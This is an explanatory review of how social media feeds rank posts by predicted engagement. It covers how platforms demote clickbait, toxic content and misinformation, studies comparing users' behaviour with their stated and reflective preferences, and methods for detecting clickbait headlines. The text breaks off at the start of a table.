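# Down-ranking clickbait, misinformation and toxic content in recommender systems: methods, tests and users' values

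## How a feed is ranked and what demotion changes

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or articles, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and LinkedIn all use one. Most of these systems order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. But people also click on things they would rather not have seen, and argue under posts they dislike, so platforms lower the position of some items. This is called demotion, or down-ranking.

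Much of the work on demotion concerns clickbait, toxic content and misinformation. Clickbait is a headline, image or opening line that attracts clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the item contains. Toxic content is abuse, insults or threats likely to drive people out of a conversation. Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the person posting it knows that. An item can belong to one category without belonging to the others, as when a clickbait headline is true or a false claim is politely worded.

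### From a pool of posts to a feed

Companies publish little about their ranking systems, but the systems have a good deal in common. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified general design, based on public documents and the authors' experience at several platforms. The platform first moderates content by removing items that break its rules, and whatever remains is available to recommend. When a user opens the app, four steps follow.

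1. **Gather candidates.** A fast, deliberately over-broad search cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand.
2. **Predict engagement.** For each candidate, a model estimates the probability of each action the user might take.
3. **Combine the predictions.** A formula turns them into one number, the ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by it.
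4. **Apply final rules.** Here the system compares items with each other, for instance to keep one topic or one source from filling the screen.

X's feed is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and again in 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version, which gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A small model narrowed these down, and a large neural network then predicted replies, reposts, likes, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback for each remaining post. LinkedIn ranks its feed in broadly the same way. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), its model predicts, among other things, whether a member will stay on a post beyond a set time, like it, comment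 on it or share it, and "business logic" then adjusts the sorted list.

The third step is usually a weighted sum. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities of each action, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights the platform gives those actions, then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Formulas used in practice add other terms to this. Some are quality signals, which are item scores that are the same for every user, such as the credibility of the item's source.

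Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities in the sum from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts that a platform can check against what users go on to do, while the weights are a judgement about how much each action is worth. On X in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Social Media Today reported that by August 2026 the reply had fallen to about 5, while copying a post's link counted about 20. Negative actions had much larger weights, with −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by a probability, however, and reports are rare. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds at a weight of 0.5.

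Any such list soon goes out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after the 2023 release, noted that platforms tend to change their weights often and that Twitter had already changed its own once since publishing them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an outside reader who follows each release of X's code, counted four further changes to the "not interested" weight between August and early December 2026, which left it at −55.72. The public code is also incomplete. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari, 2026) reported that X held back the systems in which Grok, its AI model, predicts whether a post breaks the rules.

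### Three invented posts

In this invented example, a platform uses illustrative weights of 1 for a click, 5 for a comment and 10 for a share to rank three posts for one user. Post A has a teasing headline, post B is a solid news report, and post C is a friend's update.

| Post | Click (×1) | Comment (×5) | Share (×10) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: teasing headline | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
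| B: solid report | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.28 |
| C: friend's update | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22 |

Post A comes first, though nobody at this platform decided to favour clickbait. A comment counts five times as much as a click, and a share ten times, but clicks are common while comments and shares are rare. Teasing headlines are good at getting clicks, so two thirds of A's score comes from clicks. The user is only half as likely to comment on A as on B, and less likely to share it, but the score is a sum, so A's extra clicks make up the difference.

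Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility, meaning that one kind of engagement can always substitute for another at a fixed rate. They argue that it helps misinformation on X because posts that link to low-credibility sites get a larger share of their engagement from quick reactions. In their dataset of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on an average low-credibility post, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement.

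Changing the weights can lower a post's rank. In the invented example, any click weight below 0.8 puts B ahead of A. But a new weight applies to every post, including harmless ones that people click on for good reasons, and a high score on one action can still offset a low score on another. When Li and Gao re-created X's ranking in a simulation and tried different weights, the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts barely narrowed, and in some versions it grew. The simulation was fitted to real posts but had no live users, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number.

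The ranking also depends on the viewer. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) reports that on Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked things in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. Such habits can decide whether clickbait ranks first. In our example, the users who click most get the most clickbait, whatever they think of it. If a user clicks twice as often on everything but comments and shares as before, A scores 0.50 and B 0.38, widening A's narrow lead. If the user instead clicks half as often, A scores 0.20 and B 0.23, so the solid report ranks first.

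### What demotion does to a post

Demotion lowers an item's ranking score without removing the item. Suppose a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, marks post A as probable clickbait. The platform then cuts A's score by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, which moves it below both B and C. A user who closes the app after reading two posts will not see A, but anyone who keeps scrolling or visits the page of the account that posted it will.

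The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the other candidates' scores. If they are all below 0.20 for a user, A still comes first and the penalty changes nothing for that user. If several hundred candidates have similar scores, the same penalty could push A so far down that hardly anyone reaches it. A platform has to measure views to know how much exposure it has taken from a category, because it can't infer this from the size of the penalty.

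A feed can also demote a post without a penalty, by withholding credit for some of its predicted engagement. X's code now contains labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. In the example, removing post A's credit for clicks lowers its score to 0.10.

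Demotion differs from three other measures that a platform or a researcher might take against the same post:

- Removal takes the post off the platform for everyone. It normally requires that the post break a rule, and most clickbait breaks none.
- Labelling attaches a notice, such as a fact-check, and by itself leaves the ranking score alone. Platforms can and do combine it with demotion.
- Hiding takes the post out of one user's feed altogether while other users can still receive it. Several experiments hide posts in place of demoting them. Hiding is the stronger treatment, which matters when someone uses such an experiment to predict what demotion would do.

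### Why platforms rank by engagement anyway

Platforms keep clicks and similar signals in the formula, even though post A wins so easily because of them, partly because behavioural data is so plentiful. Users produce it all day without being asked, and Stray and colleagues put its volume many orders of magnitude above what surveys or paid raters can provide.

Platforms rank by engagement mainly because it works commercially. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, with seven major platforms represented. Several of the platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for long periods, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often (on Facebook in 2020, they spent about 20% less time over three months). The difference can't all be attributed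 to predicted engagement, because the ordinary feeds in these tests also used many other ranking terms, but it is large enough that companies are unlikely to ignore it.

There is much less agreement about which engagements to reward, and by how much. Workshop participants thought that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, predict whether a user will return better than quick ones do. This fits the heavy weights on comments and shares in the invented example. But finding the weights that bring the most people back would take many large, long experiments, and the participants knew of no agreed method.

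Cunningham and colleagues point out that the common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean four things, because a metric can serve as an objective at four levels.

| Level | What the metric is for | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets the target for a team or the whole firm | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Judges 6 to 12 months of changes against a random group of users who did not get them | Change in views, daily users or quality |
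| Launch test | Decides whether to release one change, usually after one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the score | Orders the items in one user's feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The levels can conflict. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users came back. If YouTube had counted only clicks in its launch test, it would have rejected the change. Clickbait benefits from the same conflict. Even if a company cares only about how many people return next month, and its staff dislike teasing headlines, a headline that raises the predicted chance of a click will rank higher as long as that prediction is a term in the score.

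Watch time has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In October 2026, X announced that it would better predict how long people spend on a post and look for posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story may hold attention just as well as a useful explanation.

### Wanting, saying and endorsing

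Ranking and demotion both raise the question of what counts as evidence of what a user wants. Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's behaviour seems to show they want. For example, a click on post A suggests that the user wanted to see it. A stated preference is what the same user says when asked, perhaps that A was a waste of time. A reflective preference is what the user would endorse after thinking it over, which may not match either of the others. Someone may call celebrity gossip worthless in a survey but, on reflection, be glad to have ten minutes of it after work.

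The last idea was already present when people began to describe these problems as alignment problems. Alignment is AI researchers' term for getting a system to act on the values of the people it serves. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon called for recommenders that serve what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate". They hoped the work would also be practice for aligning more powerful AI, though they later conceded that the evidence for the concrete harms they had listed was weak. In *What are you optimizing for?* (workshop paper 2020, preprint 2021), Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell named the "recommender alignment problem" and called clickbait one of the earliest recognised cases of misalignment. They found that companies kept fixing such cases in the same way: name the unwanted category, have people label examples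 of it, train a model on the labels, and adjust the ranking. They criticised this approach as slow and reactive, and said it favours the problems designers happen to notice.

A much larger group, again led by Stray, published the first version of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* in 2022. It uses the language of alignment alongside that of fairness, well-being, human rights and "integrity", the industry's word for dealing with content that violates its policies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) still uses the language of alignment to describe a study of 715 X users, in which posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them.

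The word leaves open whose values should take priority. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell wanted recommendations to fit the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, but declined to say how to rank those goals when they conflict. The larger group listed this question among the major open problems.

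## Choosing what the ranking should serve: clicks, stated wishes, reflection or the public good

A platform can judge a ranking by what users do, what they say they want or what they would endorse on reflection, and these can differ. It can also judge the ranking by its effects on society.

| Standard | A good feed shows people things that they... | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | click on, watch, share or reply to | Activity logs |
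| Answers | say they want when someone asks | Surveys and "show less" buttons |
| Reflective judgement | would endorse with time and information to think it over | Long interviews, or settings people choose in advance |
| Effects on society | can see without other people being worse off | Experiments on beliefs, hostility and the like |

Behaviour, answers and reflection are all ways of finding out what the user wants. The public good also includes people who never open the app, such as the family of someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine, so a platform can satisfy a user completely and still do harm.

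### Why clicks can mislead

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party host who wonders whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who goes only by what people eat can't tell which, and may make matters worse by bringing more. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

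Applied to a feed, the argument runs as follows.

1. A platform sees what users do, but has very little data on how much they valued it.
2. Impulse makes some of a user's decisions. When an item appeals to impulse, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.
3. What the user actually wants is what their slower, forward-looking judgement wants.
4. Items differ in how strongly they appeal to impulse, and the platform has an enormous number to choose from.
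5. So when a new ranking makes people stay longer, their behaviour during the session doesn't reveal whether they liked the feed more or just found it harder to leave.

A platform can make this mistake without being greedy. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, and they point out that a well-meaning browser add-on would make the same mistake if it re-ranked posts using only engagement.

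Their model makes the problem precise. An item is worth v on average to a user who still wants more, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to impulse, which keeps the user scrolling either way. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. An average session contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted, followed by p/(1 − p) items that they didn't, which gives:

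Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises the number of items viewed and lowers their value to the user. The table shows this with illustrative numbers, where v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 29 |
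| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The interesting feed and the moreish feed both keep the user for about 14 items, so they look the same in the activity logs, but the interesting feed is worth 29 to the user and the moreish feed only 1. If moreishness rises a little further, the user expects to lose by visiting at all and quits the platform. A company tracking session length would see it climb steadily and then collapse. This is how the authors explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

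In the model, ranking by engagement serves users almost as well as possible when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. It serves them badly when the most engaging content is more moreish, or when that content takes longer and gives less value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Moreish items are often more enjoyable too, in which case the best feed for the user may include some of them, and a platform that demoted them all would go too far.

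Surveys can help tell these cases apart. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, but only up to a point, the content is probably valuable but also too moreish. That conclusion depends on the third premise, which the authors assume without trying to prove. A person's slower judgement can also be wrong, as when someone plans to read only serious news and then misses the gossip.

### Are survey answers any better?

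The standard objection to relying on stated wishes is that people give survey answers that sound respectable. A user who asks for more science and less gossip may be describing how they'd like to be seen, in which case their clicks are better evidence of what they want. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over answers, partly for this reason.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing hurried and unhurried behaviour instead of using surveys. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) had 981 Americans choose four films from 42 that strangers appeared to recommend. The researchers assigned the strangers' names at random, so a recommender might or might not seem to share the participant's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

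Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the person recommending it came from their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those in a hurry. The researchers then trained a recommender system on each set of choices. The system trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Their choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was smaller for the men in a hurry. As expected, the system trained on hurried choices still favoured own-group recommendations more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the other system.

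The same team then studied Facebook. In the US, 662 users shared their screens while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed. The users rated their friends' posts from 1 to 7 by how much they wanted to see them. Facebook ranked posts from friends of another race lower than posts from friends of the user's own race, even when the user had rated them equally. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of the ratings appeared nearly as high in the feed as other-race posts in the second-lowest quarter. The researchers found the same pattern in India between Hindus and Muslims.

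The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know, Facebook's friend-suggestion feature. In a separate survey, people reported thinking harder about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to, which fits the idea that automatic behaviour causes the bias. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The worry about respectable answers applies here too, because people may have overrated posts by friends of other races. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked to guess its purpose mentioned it. They also argue that polite answers should have produced an apparent bias in People You May Know. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the interviewers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, and people have much less reason to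 distort their answer to that question.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

The results differ for political content. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one's tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

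The researchers report the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much a measure usually varies in the chronological feed. Twitter's ranking raised hostility towards the reader's political opponents by 0.24 SD, partisanship by 0.24 SD and anger by 0.47 SD. Among political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.75 SD. The ranking also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Around the same time, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that toxic tweets were about 49% more common in people's ranked timelines than among all the tweets from the accounts they followed.

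When asked what they wanted, users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, users' behaviour conflicted with their stated wishes, much as the potato chip argument predicts, while there was little sign of a conflict for other tweets. On this evidence, users dislike the political tweets that engagement ranking gives them, but not the ranked feed as a whole.

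Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked tweets by people's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. For example, a Democrat's simulated feed would have fewer tweets from Republicans, especially ones insulting Democrats, but about as many tweets insulting Republicans as before. The simulated feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about their opponents.

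The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other political side to choose from. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and nobody used the simulated feed. The results show what people would choose from a small and rather angry selection, which may differ from what they would choose from everything on the platform.

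### Why race and politics come out differently

On Facebook, ranking by users' ratings would have reduced favouritism towards their own race or religion. On Twitter, ranking by users' survey answers seems to have increased favouritism towards their own party. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate. A person might scroll past a friend of another race unintentionally, and regret it on finding out, but avoid the other party's tweets on purpose. If so, slowing people down would weaken the first habit but not the second.

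Another explanation is that people are more ashamed of racial prejudice than of disliking the other party. People would then hide racial prejudice in surveys but openly express political prejudice, even if both were equally deliberate. Neither study can rule this out. One study also looked at posts by friends, while the other looked at tweets, many of them from public figures or strangers.

Either way, the Twitter result weakens the claim that survey answers reflect only a wish to look respectable. Participants with that motive would presumably have rejected insults aimed at both sides.

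### When people argue with what they dislike

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, asked people about their values in general rather than about single tweets. It recruited US participants in September and October 2024 and measured how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they chose. A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed.

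From this, the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to move from followed accounts into the For You feed. They compared the result with the user's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, at 0.302, while the values that X amplified had a slight negative correlation with them, at −0.150.

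The party difference was large, and so was the difference between kinds of engagement.

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a replication, the figure for amplified values was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly above zero for Republicans, so the misalignment holds mainly for Democrats.

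Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain it. People like and repost things they agree with, but often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, yet in X's published weights a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. X's former head of product has since said that the company changed how it treats predicted replies. A Democrat who keeps answering posts they object to could cause the system to show them more of those posts. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that people engage out of agreement or anger, and platforms treat both as a desire for more.

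This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, few of them replies, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein suggested another explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may simply carry more right-wing content. X's ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, rule-following and security over posts expressing care for others or for nature. This might produce a party gap even if nobody replied in anger.

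Holding a value is also different from wanting to read about it. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may come to X for jokes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) addresses this more directly by having X users choose which values their feed should favour. The resulting order did not correlate with X's engagement ranking.

### Giving people time to think

People answering questions about twenty tweets in a row don't reflect much. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to capture more considered judgements from a small group of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would want in an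 ideal feed. The researchers kept only participants who had engaged with low-quality news in the first task and gave it at most one coin in the second.

Twenty of these people took part in hour-long interviews. Each picked one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said what values should guide that person's feed, and built the feed from 15 real Facebook posts while explaining their choices. Finally, they compared their feed with the same posts ranked by total engagement. The researchers had participants choose for someone else partly to reduce the pressure to make themselves look good.

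The feeds participants built resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly shuffled feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top and were about as politically mixed as the engagement version. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and only five mentioned entertainment. One participant hesitated over a post that was factually accurate but likely to stir up bad feeling between the parties.

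Four of the twenty ended up with something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. More time to think doesn't help much when people lack the information to act on their conclusions.

Encouragingly, these feeds stayed politically mixed, while the simulated Twitter feed did not. One possible reason is that participants were arranging a whole feed, so they could put Fox News next to CNN, whereas a person judging one tweet at a time can't ask for balance. Another is that they were choosing for someone else, and people may want more balance for a stranger than for themselves. So the study is as much about what young people think is good for others as about what they want. It also can't show how common the gap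 is, because Kim and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't have one.

### When users' wishes and social goals conflict

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that even accurate predictions of what each user wants can add up to bad results for everyone. One of her examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose songs from a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that got a lucky start rose up the list and attracted more downloads. Together, these choices made a song's quality a poor guide to whether it became a hit, though nobody wanted that outcome.

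Lerman's paper is a theoretical argument, and its claims about polarisation and mental health go well beyond a music chart. But the simulated Twitter feed shows how the conflict could arise in politics. If each feed follows its user's answers, Democrats and Republicans each read attacks on the other party. Users get what they asked for, and any harm falls on the people attacked and on a country that both sides have to govern together.

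Two invented users show what this means for demotion.

Suppose a user says they want less outrage in their feed but reads every outraged post in it. Judged by their behaviour, the platform should keep showing these posts, but judged by their stated wish it should demote them, and concern for everyone else probably favours demotion too. What the user would endorse on reflection is harder to know. They may read the posts on impulse and wish they didn't. They may enjoy the arguments but have given the answer that sounded respectable. Or they may be a campaigner who hates the posts and reads them in order to reply, in which case "less outrage" was a poor description of what they wanted.

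A platform can find out more by demoting outrage for this user for a month, telling them so, and making the change easy to undo. If they keep the change, that deliberate choice supports their survey answer. If they undo it, the platform learns that the answer was misleading, and the trial has done little harm. Many people never touch their settings, however, so keeping the change may reflect inertia, and it would help to ask again at the end of the month.

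The second user has thought carefully about the news and wants only one side of it. Perhaps they have twenty minutes a day and trust three outlets, or are tired of reading commentators who insult people like them. The earlier essay version of the Twitter audit noted that people might still prefer divisive or hostile content after reflection. This user's behavior, stated wishes and considered views all agree, so a platform that demotes their chosen news can't claim to be serving their deeper wishes. It has to show that the content harms other people and that demoting it reduces the harm.

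The case for overruling a reader's choice to prevent harm depends on the content. It is weak for accurate, civil reporting from one political side. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds which only echo people's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but that fear is a weak reason for overruling a particular reader. The case is much stronger for false claims or abuse from either side, because they hurt people who had no say in the reader's choice.

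There is some room for compromise, because people are indifferent to much of what they see. In a variant of the simulated Twitter feed, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring those that didn't express hostility towards a political opponent, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with Twitter's ranking, without giving readers more from their own side, and it never put a tweet above one the reader had rated higher. When a reader says they want the insults and not the civil alternative, tie-breaking can't help, and the platform has to choose between that reader's wishes and other people's interests.

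## Identifying clickbait

To demote clickbait, a platform needs a definition it can apply to millions of posts, and Facebook has published several. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, described click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, turned this into two tests: whether the headline withholds information that a reader needs to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerates the article and so creates misleading expectations. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet" withholds information. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, because apples are only bad for people who eat too many.

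A headline can withhold information or exaggerate and still lead to something worth reading. In *ClickGuard*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) add that clickbait offers very little reward for the click. Clickbait therefore withholds or exaggerates to win clicks on content that offers readers little. An honest teaser may use the same wording, but its article delivers what the headline promised.

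Unlike clickbait, engagement bait collects reactions inside the feed, and there is often nothing to click on. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* gives examples such as posts that ask people to comment "amen" or solve an easy sum. Spam is mass or deceptive posting, such as a network of accounts faking engagement with each other's posts, and its headlines may be accurate. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* lists clickbait and engagement bait together as low-quality content, but a detector built for one will often miss the other.

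Three invented items show why clickbait is hard to detect.

| Item | Clicks per 1,000 views | Typical time after the click | Likes, comments and shares per 100 clicks | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse: "When does tonight's eclipse start?" (the article answers in its first line) | 90 | 8 seconds | 1 | 90% |
| Laptop: "This one setting makes any laptop fast again" (a ten-minute video that reveals the setting in minute nine, and it rarely helps) | 120 | 8 minutes | 5 | 25% |
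| Bridge: "Engineers opened up the old bridge. Nobody expected this" (a careful report on hidden corrosion) | 110 | 4 minutes | 7 | 80% |

Only the laptop video is clickbait by the definition above. A platform could easily identify clickbait if it had the survey answers in the last column for every post. Such answers are scarce, so platforms began with what people do after they click.

### Behaviour after the click

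Facebook's 2014 change used two signals. If people click a link and come straight back, they probably didn't find what they wanted. If many people click but few like or comment on the post when they return, the article probably wasn't worth much to them either. Both signals use data the platform already has and can be measured without anyone reading the article.

Short reading times and few comments can make a useful article look like clickbait. People who open an article to find out when an eclipse will happen leave within seconds because they have their answer, and hardly any of them comment. Digiday raised this problem when Facebook announced that it would use these signals, warning that the change might hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently. Matt Galligan of Circa, a news service built on brevity, made the same complaint.

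Chartbeat's *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* argued that brief stories wouldn't stand out much, because Facebook was looking for people who came straight back. Most page views on the internet get less than 15 seconds of attention, the analytics firm wrote, and long articles do little better than short ones. This reasoning is fair for a three-paragraph news item, but it doesn't help an article that answers a question in one line. Comparing the time people spend with the time the article takes to read would help more.

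In April 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook would give reading time a larger role in its ranking by predicting how long each user would spend on an article after clicking. YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time had a similar aim. YouTube explained that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. It made the switch for suggested videos that March and later for search. Views immediately fell by 20%.

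YouTube credited a video for lengthening the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next, and not simply for being long. Some creators had been shortening their videos to raise the percentage that viewers watched, and YouTube told them this wouldn't help. It told others that padding their videos might not help either, because bored viewers leave.

But viewers don't always leave. People watch the laptop video for eight minutes because they still haven't learned which setting to change, and ranking by watch time rewards the video for this. YouTube has since acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal". Conversely, Tubefilter (2021) reported that some viewers watch only small slices of videos and still count as satisfied in YouTube's systems. The systems may therefore give more weight to total watch time for one person and to the share of the video watched for another.

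All of these signals also arrive late. Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* that a detector relying on clicks, comments and shares can only catch clickbait after it has spread.

Platforms can avoid some of the delay by judging the website instead of the post. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019) describes Click-Gap, a signal Facebook added in 2019. It is used to find websites that get far more clicks from Facebook than their links to and from other sites would suggest. Such a site may owe its success to the feed rather than to a reputation earned elsewhere.

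Click-Gap scores whole sites, so Facebook can apply a site's score to a new post before anyone has clicked on it. But the score is only an indirect measure of quality. A new local paper with honest headlines might have few inbound links and rely on Facebook for most of its readers, while a famous site could publish clickbait every day without producing a gap. Click-Gap also can't score a post that contains no outside link.

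### Judging the headline

Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that the 2014 change had helped but many Pages still relied on clickbait. Facebook therefore began examining the wording of headlines. Its staff classified tens of thousands of headlines using the two tests for withholding and exaggeration, and the company built a system that looked for phrases common in clickbait and rare in other headlines, much as a spam filter does. Links from Pages and sites that consistently posted clickbait headlines then appeared lower in the feed.

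Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook would also judge individual posts. They had found that separate detectors for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate worked better than one detector for both, and they were starting to test other languages. That August, Huddleston (2017) reported in *Facebook Declares War on Video Clickbait* a further change aimed at posts with fake play buttons.

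Academic work on clickbait grew around the 2017 Clickbait Challenge competition. Its organisers collected 38,830 Twitter posts from 27 US news outlets and had five crowd workers score each one on a four-point scale. In *Click it or Leave it*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) combined this data with two other collections and sampled 40,000 headlines, half of them clickbait. Their detector uses a numerical representation of each headline's meaning and 15 simple measures, such as how often the headline uses "you", superlatives, numbers or exclamation marks.

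The main measure of the detector's performance was its F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged headlines that are clickbait, and recall (R), the share of clickbait that the detector flags.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Their detector scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.82 for the simple measures alone and 0.86 for a larger representation of meaning alone. They also tested general-purpose language models on the headlines. The best, Gemini-3 Flash with examples in its instructions, scored 0.84.

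Other studies have found that specially trained detectors do better on headlines than language models given only instructions and examples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*, used the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user suggests. They had GPT-4o argue for and against each headline, then trained a smaller model on the headline and both arguments. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, tested detectors on Croatian news headlines from 2000 to 2024.

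| Study | Headlines tested | Best language model with instructions | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
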